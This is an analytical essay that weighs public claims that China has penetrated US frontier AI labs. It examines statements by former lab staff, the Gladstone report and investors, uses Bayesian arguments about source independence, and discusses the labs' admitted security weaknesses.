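He offered very little evidence. According to Infobae, he said that people inside the companies talk about spies, sometimes as a joke, but insisted that the matter was serious. He also complained that the labs run no background checks on their employees for what could be "superweapon" technology. He attributed China's rapid progress to copying and stealing from the United States, and much of it to distillation.

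The background checks are the part of this he is best placed to know about. Both companies hired him, and US law requires an employer to get an applicant's written permission before it buys a background report from an outside agency, so he would probably know if either had bought one on him. The reports of what he said differ slightly, since NDTV has him describing the vetting as minimal rather than absent. He would know less about what the companies checked for other jobs, or what they did without asking permission.

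The talk inside the companies is the weakest kind of hearsay unless some of it concerned a particular case, and no report of the interview mentions one. Distillation can be done without a spy, so the 90% looks like an inference from the companies' weak protection, which he knows well, and a general view of China. He may have had better evidence and kept it back, but when Bet-David asked how sure he was, it would have been natural to say at least that he knew of a case.

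Coxon acknowledged that he was no specialist in security procedures. He was discussing which controls the labs should adopt, not retracting his claim about spies. But the admission still bears on that claim, because judging how likely a state is to have got past a lab's defences takes much the same expertise as designing them.

When Bet-David brought up Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive who is Asian American, Coxon said he did not consider Chen a spy and rejected stereotyping people because they are Chinese. The lack of names should not count against his claim, but he could have said, without identifying anybody, that he had seen an incident or that someone in security had described one to him.

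Triolo called the statement irresponsible because it made such an accusation without evidence. His objection is no reason to think that the labs are free of spies.

The accusation could affect many people. UDN cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo showing that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States are from China and 37% are American. Antena 3 gives the same figures but opens its report by restating them as a claim that almost 40% of employees are Chinese. The figures show only where researchers come from, not whom they work for.

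The NDTV, Infobae and UDN reports include no reply from either lab. A denial from someone who knew about the investigations would have been some evidence against the claims, though even that person could only have known about spies the company had looked for.

Colleagues did back another of Coxon's claims. His resignation thread said that people building AI seriously believe it could kill everyone. Within about a day, according to Nolan, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also posted that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Coxon had been well placed to know what his colleagues thought, and they could easily confirm it. Their support is some evidence that he is honest and understands opinion inside Anthropic, but it does little to show that he knows who passes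 documents to Beijing.

He can't have had the Alfozan case in mind while he worked at the labs, either. He left Anthropic almost three weeks before the recorder was placed in the conference room, and he had left OpenAI before that.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the previous year about OpenAI's security, which he thought was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, who mostly found it helpful.

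He said a major security incident a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the leadership was very unhappy about this and he received a formal warning. He said a human resources employee told him that worrying about CCP espionage was racist and unconstructive.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the security memo.

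OpenAI disputes this. When Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote about the incident in July 2024, a company spokeswoman told him that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure. She said OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, and had dealt with the incident and told the board before Aschenbrenner joined.

Metz reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI kept the theft from the public, and Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack* records criticism that it did not inform the authorities either.

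The two accounts don't match. Aschenbrenner describes an incident some weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked at OpenAI, but OpenAI says the incident was over before he arrived. Either he or the company may have the order wrong, or they may be talking about different incidents. If there was a second incident, he has not said publicly what it was. Either way, the only intrusion whose details are known was a modest breach of OpenAI's network, and the company did not think the intruder was working for a state.

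The hack is also a good reason to listen to former staff. OpenAI's executives told employees about it at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, so ordinary researchers knew of a real theft more than a year before the public did. It was safe to tell them because the hacker was an outsider. Telling staff is less safe when the suspect is a colleague, as the Alfozan investigation showed, and Coxon's claim is about colleagues.

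### "Lock Down the Labs"

Aschenbrenner set out his fuller case in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He does not describe any intrusion or informant at first hand, though the chapter is often cited as an insider's confirmation that China is already stealing from the labs. Some of it does read that way, such as his claim that the labs are all but handing the CCP the secrets of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.

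Most of what he reports from experience is about weak security. He writes that thousands of people have access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that the research isn't compartmentalised. Staff keep their work on online services that are easy to hack. They talk about it at parties in San Francisco, and passers-by can look through the office windows. He thinks quantitative trading firms do better, because they mostly keep their secrets even though an hour's conversation could give away their advantage too.

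A researcher can see this sort of thing for himself, and Aschenbrenner complained about it inside OpenAI before he had a public audience. The Washington Times (2024) reported that insiders from several labs also described poor security to Gladstone AI. Aschenbrenner's account is strongest for OpenAI in 2023 and early 2024, and weaker for labs where he never worked. For Google DeepMind, he relies on the company's own admission that it was at level 0 on a security scale from 0 to 4.

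He heard other parts in conversation. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone credited on the paper about Google's Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. If so, a Chinese company was recruiting aggressively, which might well bring it some secrets, but an open job offer is not espionage. A security expert told him that even after a private company's crash security programme, China could probably still take the weights of an AGI model if that were its top priority. This is a judgement about how vulnerable the weights would be if China made that effort, which it might or might not do.

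Aschenbrenner also quotes Andreessen's assumption that China downloads everything every night, without claiming he can confirm it. A reader who finds it in an essay by a former OpenAI employee could easily take it for inside knowledge, but it is an investor's guess. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner mentions his own joke that the labs share their algorithmic advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones. Coxon said that people at the labs joke about this. Aschenbrenner was one of them, and his chapter describes no case behind the joke.

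Two passages in the chapter are evidence against full penetration. Aschenbrenner predicts that the labs will leak their key breakthroughs to the CCP within the next 12 to 24 months, an odd prediction if China were already copying all their research every night. He also calls it a "saving grace" that the Chinese leadership had probably not grasped how important AGI would be, and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He says some secrets were already leaking, but his main argument is that the labs must improve their security before the serious attempts begin.

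The chapter is good evidence that the labs were vulnerable in 2024, but it offers little further evidence that a state had penetrated any of them.

### What an insider would have to report

Suppose a former researcher said, "In the spring of 2025 our head of security told eleven of us that someone had copied a training repository to an outside account. The company replaced our laptops the next week, and the FBI interviewed two of us." This statement gives a time, a kind of loss and a basis of knowledge without naming a suspect and risking a witch-hunt. Ten other people could contradict it, and the company would have invoices for the new laptops. If journalists spent a few weeks calling those people and the story held up, it would be strong evidence of a theft.

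A former employee's account of a theft would be stronger evidence that the theft happened than that a foreign state was involved. A researcher can witness a theft without knowing who received the files, and in both the Ding and Alfozan cases the state link has been the hardest part to establish. So an insider who blames China has to explain how the company knew. The FBI may have told the company, or investigators may have traced the files to a group they already knew. The insider should also claim only the level of compromise they know about.

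Confidentiality agreements may rule out even this much. A former employee could still say, "I was briefed on a specific case and can't describe it." Nobody could check that directly, but the speaker would be claiming more than a suspicion, and former colleagues would know if the claim was false. The former employee could also take the details to the FBI or Congress and say publicly that they had done so.

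Researchers who know nothing about any investigation could still report attempts to recruit them. A foreign service that recruits one researcher has probably approached others who refused. If several former staff each said that a stranger had offered them money for unpublished research, gave dates, and said they had told the company, that would be direct evidence of attempts to recruit inside the labs. It would also make it somewhat more likely that someone had accepted. Neither the reports of Coxon's interview nor Aschenbrenner's chapter describes such an approach. The closest example is the ByteDance job offers that Aschenbrenner heard about from friends.

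The people best placed to know are also changing. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes such recruitment as part of OpenAI and Anthropic's response to foreign spies. These recruits are likely to learn far more about any informant than a pretraining researcher would, but they have spent their careers in a profession that punishes people for talking about such things.

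## Many unnamed interviews gathered in one report

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, almost all unnamed. They include some former intelligence officers, who seldom discuss spies in public. The paper's claim that every frontier lab is almost certainly penetrated therefore looks better supported than Coxon's, which came from one man on a podcast. How much better depends on how many of the specialists knew anything about spies and whether they learned it independently.

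### How the brothers worked

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security and so has a stake in the subject. They spent 12 months on the research and interviewed researchers and executives at leading labs, intelligence professionals, people who had hacked for governments, special forces veterans, constitutional lawyers, energy specialists and companies that build data centres. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators to judge how well it would withstand a hostile state.

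This range suited their main subject, a national superintelligence project, but constitutional lawyers and experts on gas turbines have no way of knowing whether Anthropic has a Chinese informant. The number of interviews that bear on penetration must therefore be well below 100, and Harris and Harris don't give it. The closest they come is in a passage on staff vetting, where they write that they know from "dozens of sources" that the labs' security is inadequate, but cite only one former defence official for the view that all the labs are almost certainly penetrated.

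The brothers had already done a similar investigation, in coordination with the State Department, between 2022 and early 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, but refused to say which lab had which problem, to protect their sources. One problem was that staff worked on their laptops at Starbucks. The State Department told the newspaper that Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views and was one of many sources it might consult. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond.

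The sources had good reasons to stay anonymous. In *Securing Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the brothers, Jeremie Harris said that people at OpenAI were very nervous and asked him not to tell anyone they had spoken, but that people at Anthropic seemed much more comfortable. A former researcher also told the brothers that labs were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. The authors shouldn't be faulted for leaving out the names, but readers still don't know who the sources are.

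The redactions remove more, replacing text with rows of asterisks whose length the authors randomised, so a reader can't tell whether a sentence or a page has gone. Judging by the surrounding sentences, most of the gaps hide ways to attack or defend data centres. One long gap in the introduction follows the account of Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI and may well concern the labs. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, a TIME article, that the brothers said an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House. The White House did not respond to TIME, which had itself seen only a redacted copy.

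### What each statement rests on

Six statements in the public version bear directly on whether a state has penetrated the labs.

| Speaker | Statement | Basis of knowledge | Level of compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab insiders, 2022 to early 2024 | State actors were regularly stealing the weights of leading models | Not given | Model weights taken |
| A lab researcher | A running joke that the lab is really China's leading one, because China is probably spying on all its work | Office talk | Informant or intrusion at one lab |
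| A former defence official | All the labs are almost certainly severely penetrated | His assessment, with no reasons given | Informant or intrusion at every lab |
| A former senior intelligence official | China has acquired unpublished Google research | Possibly case files or briefings | Secrets taken from one company |
| A former OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's leaders know that the CCP has probably penetrated the company | Partly a guess, partly not given | Informant or intrusion at one lab |
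| The authors | "We should assume" that China knows every US lab's algorithmic secrets | Inference, offered as a rule for planning | Secrets taken from every lab |

The claim about weights is the most serious and the hardest to trace. Harris and Harris don't say how many insiders made it, how many thefts they meant or how they knew. The same page links to an article on the 2023 hack of OpenAI, an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast with the brothers as guests, and the 2024 Washington Times article. The hack reportedly never reached OpenAI's models. In The Washington Times, it is Edouard Harris himself who says that American work "is just being stolen on a routine basis." He doesn't mention weights, and no insider in the article reports a theft.

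The insiders may still have said exactly what the brothers report, but the Washington Times article also contains a story that fits poorly with their claim. An insider recalled a lab's security official saying he wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembling the lab's own had appeared. The brothers rightly thought this naive, since a thief has little reason to reveal the theft. But if China was regularly stealing that lab's weights, the security official had not noticed, and it is hard to see how the insiders would have known.

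The joke adds almost nothing, and Coxon reported the same kind of talk.

The former defence official is a more serious witness. He had extensive experience of counterintelligence, the work of catching foreign spies, and may have seen cases that the public has not. But Harris and Harris call his view an assessment and don't say whether it came from a case at a lab or from general experience of China. Their headline claim matches his view nearly word for word, and may be either their own conclusion from all the interviews or largely his.

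He may also appear in the report twice. He told the brothers that if legislators fully understood the potential for compromise, they would push much harder for tighter controls. Earlier in the report, a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, says that if legislators knew how compromised one lab (its name is redacted) "might be", many would want to shut it all down. If these are the same man, both statements come from one source, and his only directly quoted words are more cautious than "almost certainly severely penetrated", which is the report's paraphrase.

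The former intelligence official's statement is the most useful because he names a company, a kind of loss and a recipient. He said that in cases the public doesn't know about, China had acquired unpublished Google research and made it widely accessible to university students. A senior official could have learned this from investigators. The claim is also unusually easy to follow up, because if many students could read the material, a journalist would need to find only one of them. But he doesn't say when this happened, who took the research or whether it concerned frontier models, and his claim covers only one company.

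The former OpenAI researcher disagreed with the report's claim that most lab executives underestimate foreign spies. He thought OpenAI's leaders understood the danger but didn't care, because they expected no serious punishment for bad security. He said this was "just my guess" and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking. He added that they weren't idiots and knew that the CCP had probably got in and could easily do so in the future. The guess he admitted to was about his former bosses' motives. He treated the penetration as something they already knew about, without saying how he knew of it himself.

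The authors also think the Chinese government has passed the algorithmic secrets to its leading AI companies. In a footnote, they admit they have "no specific information" about which companies, then list likely candidates, including Huawei and Alibaba. So they did not reach this view by tracing a stolen method to a company that used it.

Jeremie Harris similarly said on The Cognitive Revolution that the labs were penetrated and there was "just no way in hell that they're not". That also sounds like an inference.

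The brothers gave Perrigo more concrete details. National security officials and data-centre operators had told them about an attack on a top US technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property. In a second attack, on a similar data centre, the attackers tried and failed to disable a critical component. The public version of the report describes neither attack, and Perrigo's article doesn't identify the companies or the attackers. If the date and the attacker were known, the first attack would be better evidence than anything in the table.

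The wording also gets stronger as the report goes on, without new evidence about the labs to support the change. The researcher's joke includes "probably", and the Pentagon executive says "might be". The authors write "almost certainly" in their summary, but in the conclusion they state without qualification that China is "already spying on all our top labs".

### OpenAI's reply

A former OpenAI researcher also told the brothers that security flaws had left valuable model weights exposed to theft for months. When Perrigo asked OpenAI for comment, a spokesperson said it wasn't entirely clear what the claims referred to, and that they "appear outdated and don't reflect the current state of our security practices". The spokesperson added that OpenAI had a rigorous security programme overseen by a board committee.

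This reply doesn't deny that the flaws existed, and it doesn't mention spies. Perrigo's article doesn't mention the claim that the labs are almost certainly penetrated, and its headline describes the data centres only as vulnerable. The one outside expert it quotes, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says in effect that the labs are vulnerable too. He points out that criminal gangs have hacked the chipmaker Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. So we can't treat the reply as a denial of penetration or Allen's comment as confirmation of it.

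OpenAI and its critics partly agree that lab security has improved. Harris and Harris write that most US frontier labs have improved their security "somewhat" since the first investigation, though nowhere near enough to stop a state. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris called the earlier situation "truly catastrophically bad" and said the new one was still really bad.

The improvement in security matters because the claim about stolen weights comes from the first investigation. Better security can't undo a theft, and an informant hired in 2023 may still work at the lab, but an intruder who got into a lab's network that year may since have lost access. To support their claim that the labs are penetrated now, Harris and Harris need evidence from 2025.

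### Five sources or one rumour

Agreement among several people counts for more if they are independent sources, meaning their errors don't share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a state has an informant in a particular lab, which is odds of 0.25. An interviewee then says there is one, and the likelihood ratio of that statement is 2. The odds double to 0.5, a probability of about 33%.

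If five such people say it and each learned it separately, the likelihood ratios multiply:

$$0.25 \times 2^5 = 8$$

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of about 89%. But if all five are repeating one rumour, the last four add nothing and the probability stays at 33%. If the five drew on two separate origins, the probability would be 50%, and with three it would be 67%.

A forecaster usually doesn't know which case applies. Someone who thinks five separate sources and one rumour are equally likely might average 33% and 89% to get 61%. That is much too high, because sources are far more likely to agree when they are repeating the same rumour, so their agreement makes a shared rumour more likely.

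To see this, suppose that each person would report an informant 60% of the time if there is one and 30% of the time if there isn't. Five independent people would all report one 7.8% of the time if there is an informant and 0.24% of the time if there isn't. Five people who share a rumour would all report one 60% of the time if there is an informant and 30% of the time if there isn't. Averaging the two cases gives about 34% if there is an informant and 15% if there isn't, a ratio of only 2.2, so the forecaster should end up at about 36%. Even a forecaster who began 90% sure that the five were independent should only reach about 50%.

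This assumes that the five were the only people asked. Suppose an author asks 20 people, all of them independent, and prints five of the answers that report an informant. At least five of the 20 would report an informant almost every time if there is one, but also about 76% of the time if there isn't. The five quotations then have a combined ratio of 1.3 and raise the forecaster's probability from 20% to about 25%. If the author gave the full count and 12 of the 20 had reported an informant, the probability would be about 92%. If only six had, it would be below 1%. Real interviews never fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how much information a reader loses when the author leaves out the other answers.

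### Where the interviews came from

Harris and Harris chose their interviewees and which remarks to print, and they don't say how many people they asked about penetration. They print some disagreement, as with the former OpenAI researcher. But nobody in the report doubts that the labs are penetrated, and the reader can't tell whether none of the interviewees doubted it, some had doubts but didn't voice them, or the report left their doubts out.

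Many of the sources also came from connected circles. The authors write that they had worked for four years with "a network of insiders" at the labs and national security agencies, and that discussions with "the right friends at OpenAI" drew them into the subject in 2020. They call the Silicon Valley gossip mill a surprisingly reliable guide to what is coming in frontier AI. On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris described the special forces and intelligence specialists as an extremely small, tightly networked community whose members trust one another a great deal. This trust probably helped the brothers get honest answers about data centres, but it also makes it easy for one person's suspicion to spread through the group.

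The gossip did give the authors good first-hand evidence that secrets leave the labs. They say that as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, people were giving them updates on the labs' confidential training runs. If two outsiders could get this from friends, a patient intelligence service probably could too. But people who pass on news of training runs presumably also pass on rumours about spies.

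One belief can also reach many people through published claims. The brothers started work after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, and Edouard Harris said on the podcast that nearly everyone in the US government whose work touches on the subject has read them or knows about them. Those essays quote Andreessen's assumption about nightly downloads. An official could have read that in 2024, come to think it was common knowledge, and told the brothers a few months later that the labs were penetrated. Nothing shows that this happened, but readers can't rule it out from the public version of the report. If it did, it would be circular reporting, in which one claim returns through several channels and looks like several confirmations.

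People can make the same mistake even if they have never met or read the same essays. If a researcher in San Francisco and a retired official in Virginia both conclude that the labs must be penetrated because their security is so bad, they are relying on the same argument, and both are wrong if it is.

The brothers also describe their sources inconsistently. In the report, a "former senior national security executive" tells them about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut kept them from making compulsory check-ins, because they feared their families would be punished. On The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris attributes clearly the same story to a "defense official". Both descriptions may be accurate, and varying them may help hide the man's identity, but a reader who takes each description to be a different person will overestimate the number of sources.

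Press coverage after the report's release made the claim sound more authoritative. A month later The Washington Times (2025) wrote that Gladstone had "uncovered" that all frontier labs were almost certainly penetrated, according to interviews with lab researchers and executives, intelligence officers, hackers, lawyers and others. That makes one official's assessment and the report's conclusion sound like the finding of everyone interviewed. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China*, which retells Perrigo's article, calls the report "government-sponsored", though Perrigo had said only that the firm consults for the government. The claims in all three articles came from the same two brothers, but someone who saw all three might think that a newspaper, a magazine and a government had each confirmed the danger.

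The interviews are therefore closer to a few sources than to a hundred. Former intelligence officials can learn things that people at the labs never hear, so their statements aren't just repeated lab gossip. It seems reasonable to count two or three separate origins for the claim that China has obtained something valuable from some American lab. But they can't all be multiplied together as in the five-source example, because they concern different companies and different levels of compromise. The claim that every lab is penetrated has roughly one source, the former defence official, plus the report's own reasoning.

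### What the authors could publish

Harris and Harris could show much more without naming anyone, as they already do on other subjects. When they report the odds that AI researchers give of losing control of a superintelligent system, they say they spoke to 12 current or former lab researchers, and that those with a financial stake in a lab answered much like those without one. When one researcher called a lab's chief executive a pathological liar, they interviewed several other people who had dealt with him and reported that views varied but a majority broadly agreed. When a figure for how fast companies could build gas-powered generation seemed surprising, they checked it with people doing that work. They report no such count or check for the claim that the labs are penetrated.

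An adequate statement could be as short as this invented one:

"We asked 31 people whether a state had penetrated a frontier lab. Fourteen said yes, five said no and twelve didn't know. Of the fourteen, three had worked on a case, four had heard about one from someone who had, and seven were judging from the labs' security. Those three described two thefts, at different labs, both since 2023. Two of the three people described the same theft and gave matching dates, though they had never discussed it with each other."

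It would also help to know how the brothers found their interviewees, whether any had recommended another, and whether the interviewees had read Aschenbrenner beforehand. The brothers could say whether the Pentagon executive and the defence official are the same man.

Some of this might be risky to publish, because if only three people at a lab worked on a case, the lab could probably guess who had talked. In that case, the authors could show their notes to an outsider whom both they and their sources trust, such as a retired judge or a congressional committee staffer. The outsider would confirm the counts and publish nothing else. A forecaster could treat the seven people who based their judgment on the labs' security as roughly one source, and give the most weight to the two whose dates matched.

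## The inference from weak defences to actual penetration

Like those seven, most outsiders who say that spies are inside the labs believe that the labs' security is poor and that capable states want what the labs have, and they conclude that somebody must already have taken it. A forecaster can examine that argument without trusting whoever makes it, so a forecaster who has already weighed it should barely change their estimate when another investor repeats it.

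### What the commentators said

Andreessen made his claim about nightly downloads while arguing with Khosla about secrecy. Khosla had defended OpenAI for publishing less and less of its research. Andreessen replied that if AGI was like the atomic bomb and the labs really were a new Manhattan Project, their security was absurdly bad and "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized". Hetzner reports that Andreessen then made clear he didn't want the government to step in, and was mainly attacking closed development and the people who favour it. He introduced the downloads as "my own assumption". He may well believe in them, but they also helped him argue that a lab gains nothing by keeping its research to itself.

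His business partner, Ben Horowitz, has made a related case for open models. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a short introduction to his views, their firm a16z wrote that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion". The wording is the firm's and may be blunter than his own. The passage mentions no spy or theft. The two men have worked together for decades, so they hardly count as independent sources.

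Steinman offered to bet on his version. A bet is a good test of sincerity when someone can settle it. To settle this one, the two sides would have to agree on what counts as penetration and then persuade a lab or an intelligence agency to release its records. Someone who thinks that will never happen risks little by offering the bet. Even a serious offer at even odds would only show that Steinman thinks the claim is more likely true than not.

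Wang called it an open secret. His company sold training data to several leading labs, so he had more contact with them than most investors and probably heard plenty of their gossip. But "open secret" can mean either a theft that everyone in the business knows about or a suspicion that they all share. If he meant a known theft, he could have said roughly when it happened or what the thief took.

Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was the only one of the five running a frontier lab when he spoke. In a public interview on 10 March 2025, transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he listed what his company had asked of the White House, including help against industrial espionage. He said that many algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them,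 "and they may be succeeding".

He is also the most cautious of the five. Security staff would presumably brief him on any spy they caught, so a plain statement from him that China had taken something would be strong evidence. But a chief executive might say "may be succeeding" whether he knew of a case and couldn't discuss it or knew of none and wanted the government's help, so the phrase should change a forecaster's estimate very little.

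Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* drops Amodei's caution and says he assumes that spies have already obtained sensitive information. It also reports him as saying that AI already writes 90% of code, when he had predicted that it would do so in three to six months. The writer evidently turned a possibility into a fact both times and had no new information about spies.

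### Secrets worth stealing, and states that could steal them

Written out in full, the argument that Andreessen, Steinman and Wang rely on has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The labs' secrets are valuable.
2. Rival states want them.
3. Those states have the means to steal them.
4. The labs cannot stop a state that tries.
5. Therefore a state has already taken them.

Few people dispute that the secrets are valuable, but their value declines over time. Amodei told the same audience that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls about fourfold every year. On that trend, if somebody steals a model that cost $1 billion to train, a competitor could reproduce it a year later for about $250 million. A state would therefore gain much more from continuing access than from a single theft. For the same reason, a theft in 2023 would be worth little by now, even if it happened exactly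 as the brothers' sources described.

It is also likely that rival states want the secrets, though officials who say so are often vague about what has happened. In a position paper on open-weight models, Anthropic quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning in Paris that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI". This could refer to weights, algorithmic secrets or distillation, and he didn't say whose AI they had stolen. The paper also quotes the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, but the quoted passage is about other powers' progress in AI, not theft. SweetSpecter's failed attempt on OpenAI is better evidence that states want the secrets, because it shows somebody trying to get them. Even so, a state may want the secrets but give them a low priority.

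China clearly has the means. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to forge logins to Microsoft's email service and read senior American officials' email. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Microsoft was supplying OpenAI's computing power at the time, but nothing public suggests that these hackers reached OpenAI's models or tried to. Still, people who can get that far into Microsoft could plausibly get into a much younger company.

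VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes research by Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study, and his colleagues. They counted 40 distinct ways of attacking a lab to get its weights, and found evidence that attackers already use these methods, some of them widely. That evidence concerns the methods in general, and doesn't show that anyone has used them to take a frontier model.

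### What the labs admit about their defences

The premise that the labs cannot stop a state has the best public support, because a lab has conceded most of it. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, Anthropic says in an appendix that it designed its protections to keep model weights from criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Their scope excludes sophisticated insiders, and also state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other frontier developer is currently secure against such attackers.

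A company has little reason to admit this about itself unless it is true. It knows less about its rivals and benefits from saying that nobody does better, but others agree. According to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, the Financial Times has reported reviews that place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 on the RAND scale.

Anthropic has promised gradual security improvements, with caveats. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it hopes to keep its weights well protected against "most attackers" but won't promise a particular level of protection against future attackers. It plans to finish substantially hardening its internal systems by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that it could feasibly work on isolated networks within a year or two. By 19 October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments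 soon, though it had put less effort into the physical security that such a system would need.

A lab's security also depends on companies it doesn't control. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them. In an exchange recorded with the post, Jason Clinton of Anthropic's security team replied that a 14 May update to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own safety rules, had excluded sophisticated insiders. The post takes this to mean that Anthropic counts senior people at its cloud providers as sophisticated insiders. If that reading is right, the update settles whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments, but it doesn't make the weights any safer from an executive at a cloud company.

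All this concerns weights, and the labs' controls probably work much better for weights than for algorithmic secrets. One of the ten controls in the risk report limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If a model fills two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying it out would take 23 days, during which somebody might notice. A two-page description of the training method could be copied out in under a second, or an engineer could memorise it. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, so nobody outside the company can judge how well they work.

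A lab below SL4 may still stop many ordinary state operations. This weakens the argument only slightly, because a state can try again. If a lab stops half of such operations and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If the lab stops 90% of them, the chance is still about 41%.

### From vulnerable to penetrated

So the conclusion depends mostly on whether a state has made serious attempts, and how many. Most houses with poor locks are not burgled in a given year, and weak defences likewise can't show whether or how often a state has tried to get in.

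In the RAND study, a standard operation by a leading state service takes about 100 experienced people a year and up to $10 million, while a top-priority operation takes about 1,000 people several years and up to $1 billion. If a few lines of code are worth $100 million, the standard operation is well worth its cost, and someone in Beijing has probably realised this. Cost is a much better reason to doubt that China has made the larger effort, which would compete for resources with spying on the American military and government.

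Fear of exposure might also hold a state back. A lab that discovered an intruder would improve its security, and the US government might respond with sanctions, so an intelligence service might prefer to wait until the labs had something more valuable. But Chinese services have seldom seemed very afraid of exposure, since they kept hacking American companies through years of public accusations.

But foreign spies' activity has varied for reasons that had little to do with their targets' defences. In *Redline Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply since the middle of 2014. It credited political and military reforms in China, public exposure and pressure from the US government. Some groups may have become better at hiding. Still, American companies hadn't suddenly become hard to hack, and anyone who inferred the number of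 intrusions from the weakness of their defences would have missed the change.

Rivals also have easier ways to catch up. They can read published papers, hire people or distil a model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic again accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A company that already had Claude's weights would hardly need to do this, although an intelligence service might have them and not share them. Rivals can also do the research themselves, and Amodei credited DeepSeek with the same kind of engineering innovations as the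 American labs.

Even if a state has easier ways to obtain a model's abilities, it may also have tried to steal the weights, since intelligence services often use several methods at once. The easier methods may also stop working. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as its customer checks and defences against distillation make other ways of extracting a model's abilities harder.

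Giving each step a probability shows how much the conclusion depends on the last step. The figures below are invented and concern one lab. Each is the probability that its row is true if all the rows above it are true.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lab's secrets are worth spying for | 99% |
| A rival state wants them enough to plan an operation | 97% |
| That state has a capable intelligence service | 98% |
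| The lab cannot reliably keep such a service out | 90% |
| The service has tried, and now has an informant or an intrusion | 60% |

The probabilities of the four premises multiply to about 85%, and including the last step lowers the total to about 51%. The true figure might be somewhat higher, because a spy could get in even if one of the premises were wrong. A forecaster who put the last step at 30% would get a total of about 25%. If the last step were about copied weights instead, and were put at 15%, the total would be about 13%. Someone relying on this argument alone would need to be about 99% sure of each of the five steps to reach 95%.

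The table also shows that an admission of weak security should do little to change the estimate of anyone who already expected it. If Anthropic's risk report raises the probability of weak defences from 90% to 97%, the total rises from 51% to about 55%. Evidence that a state had repeatedly tried to penetrate the labs would matter far more, because it bears on the probability that is in doubt.

The Manhattan Project, which Andreessen had in mind, is a fair example in favour of the inference. Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs got extremely valuable secrets out despite security far stricter than any AI lab's. But Moscow had made the bomb a high priority. People also naturally cite the famous successes of espionage and forget the projects that a foreign service could have penetrated but didn't.

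### Chinese nationals on the staff

Horowitz's firm rests its version of the argument on the labs' Chinese employees. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. The usual worry is that Beijing could pressure the employees through their families, as it has done to other people. In 2017 people working for the Chinese government brought an elderly man from China to the United States to persuade his son, a former official living in New Jersey, to return. Somebody later left a note at the son's house saying his wife and children would be all right if he went back and served ten years in prison. A Brooklyn jury convicted three men over the scheme in 2023. The Berkeley students in the Gladstone report feared much the same thing, if the story is accurate.

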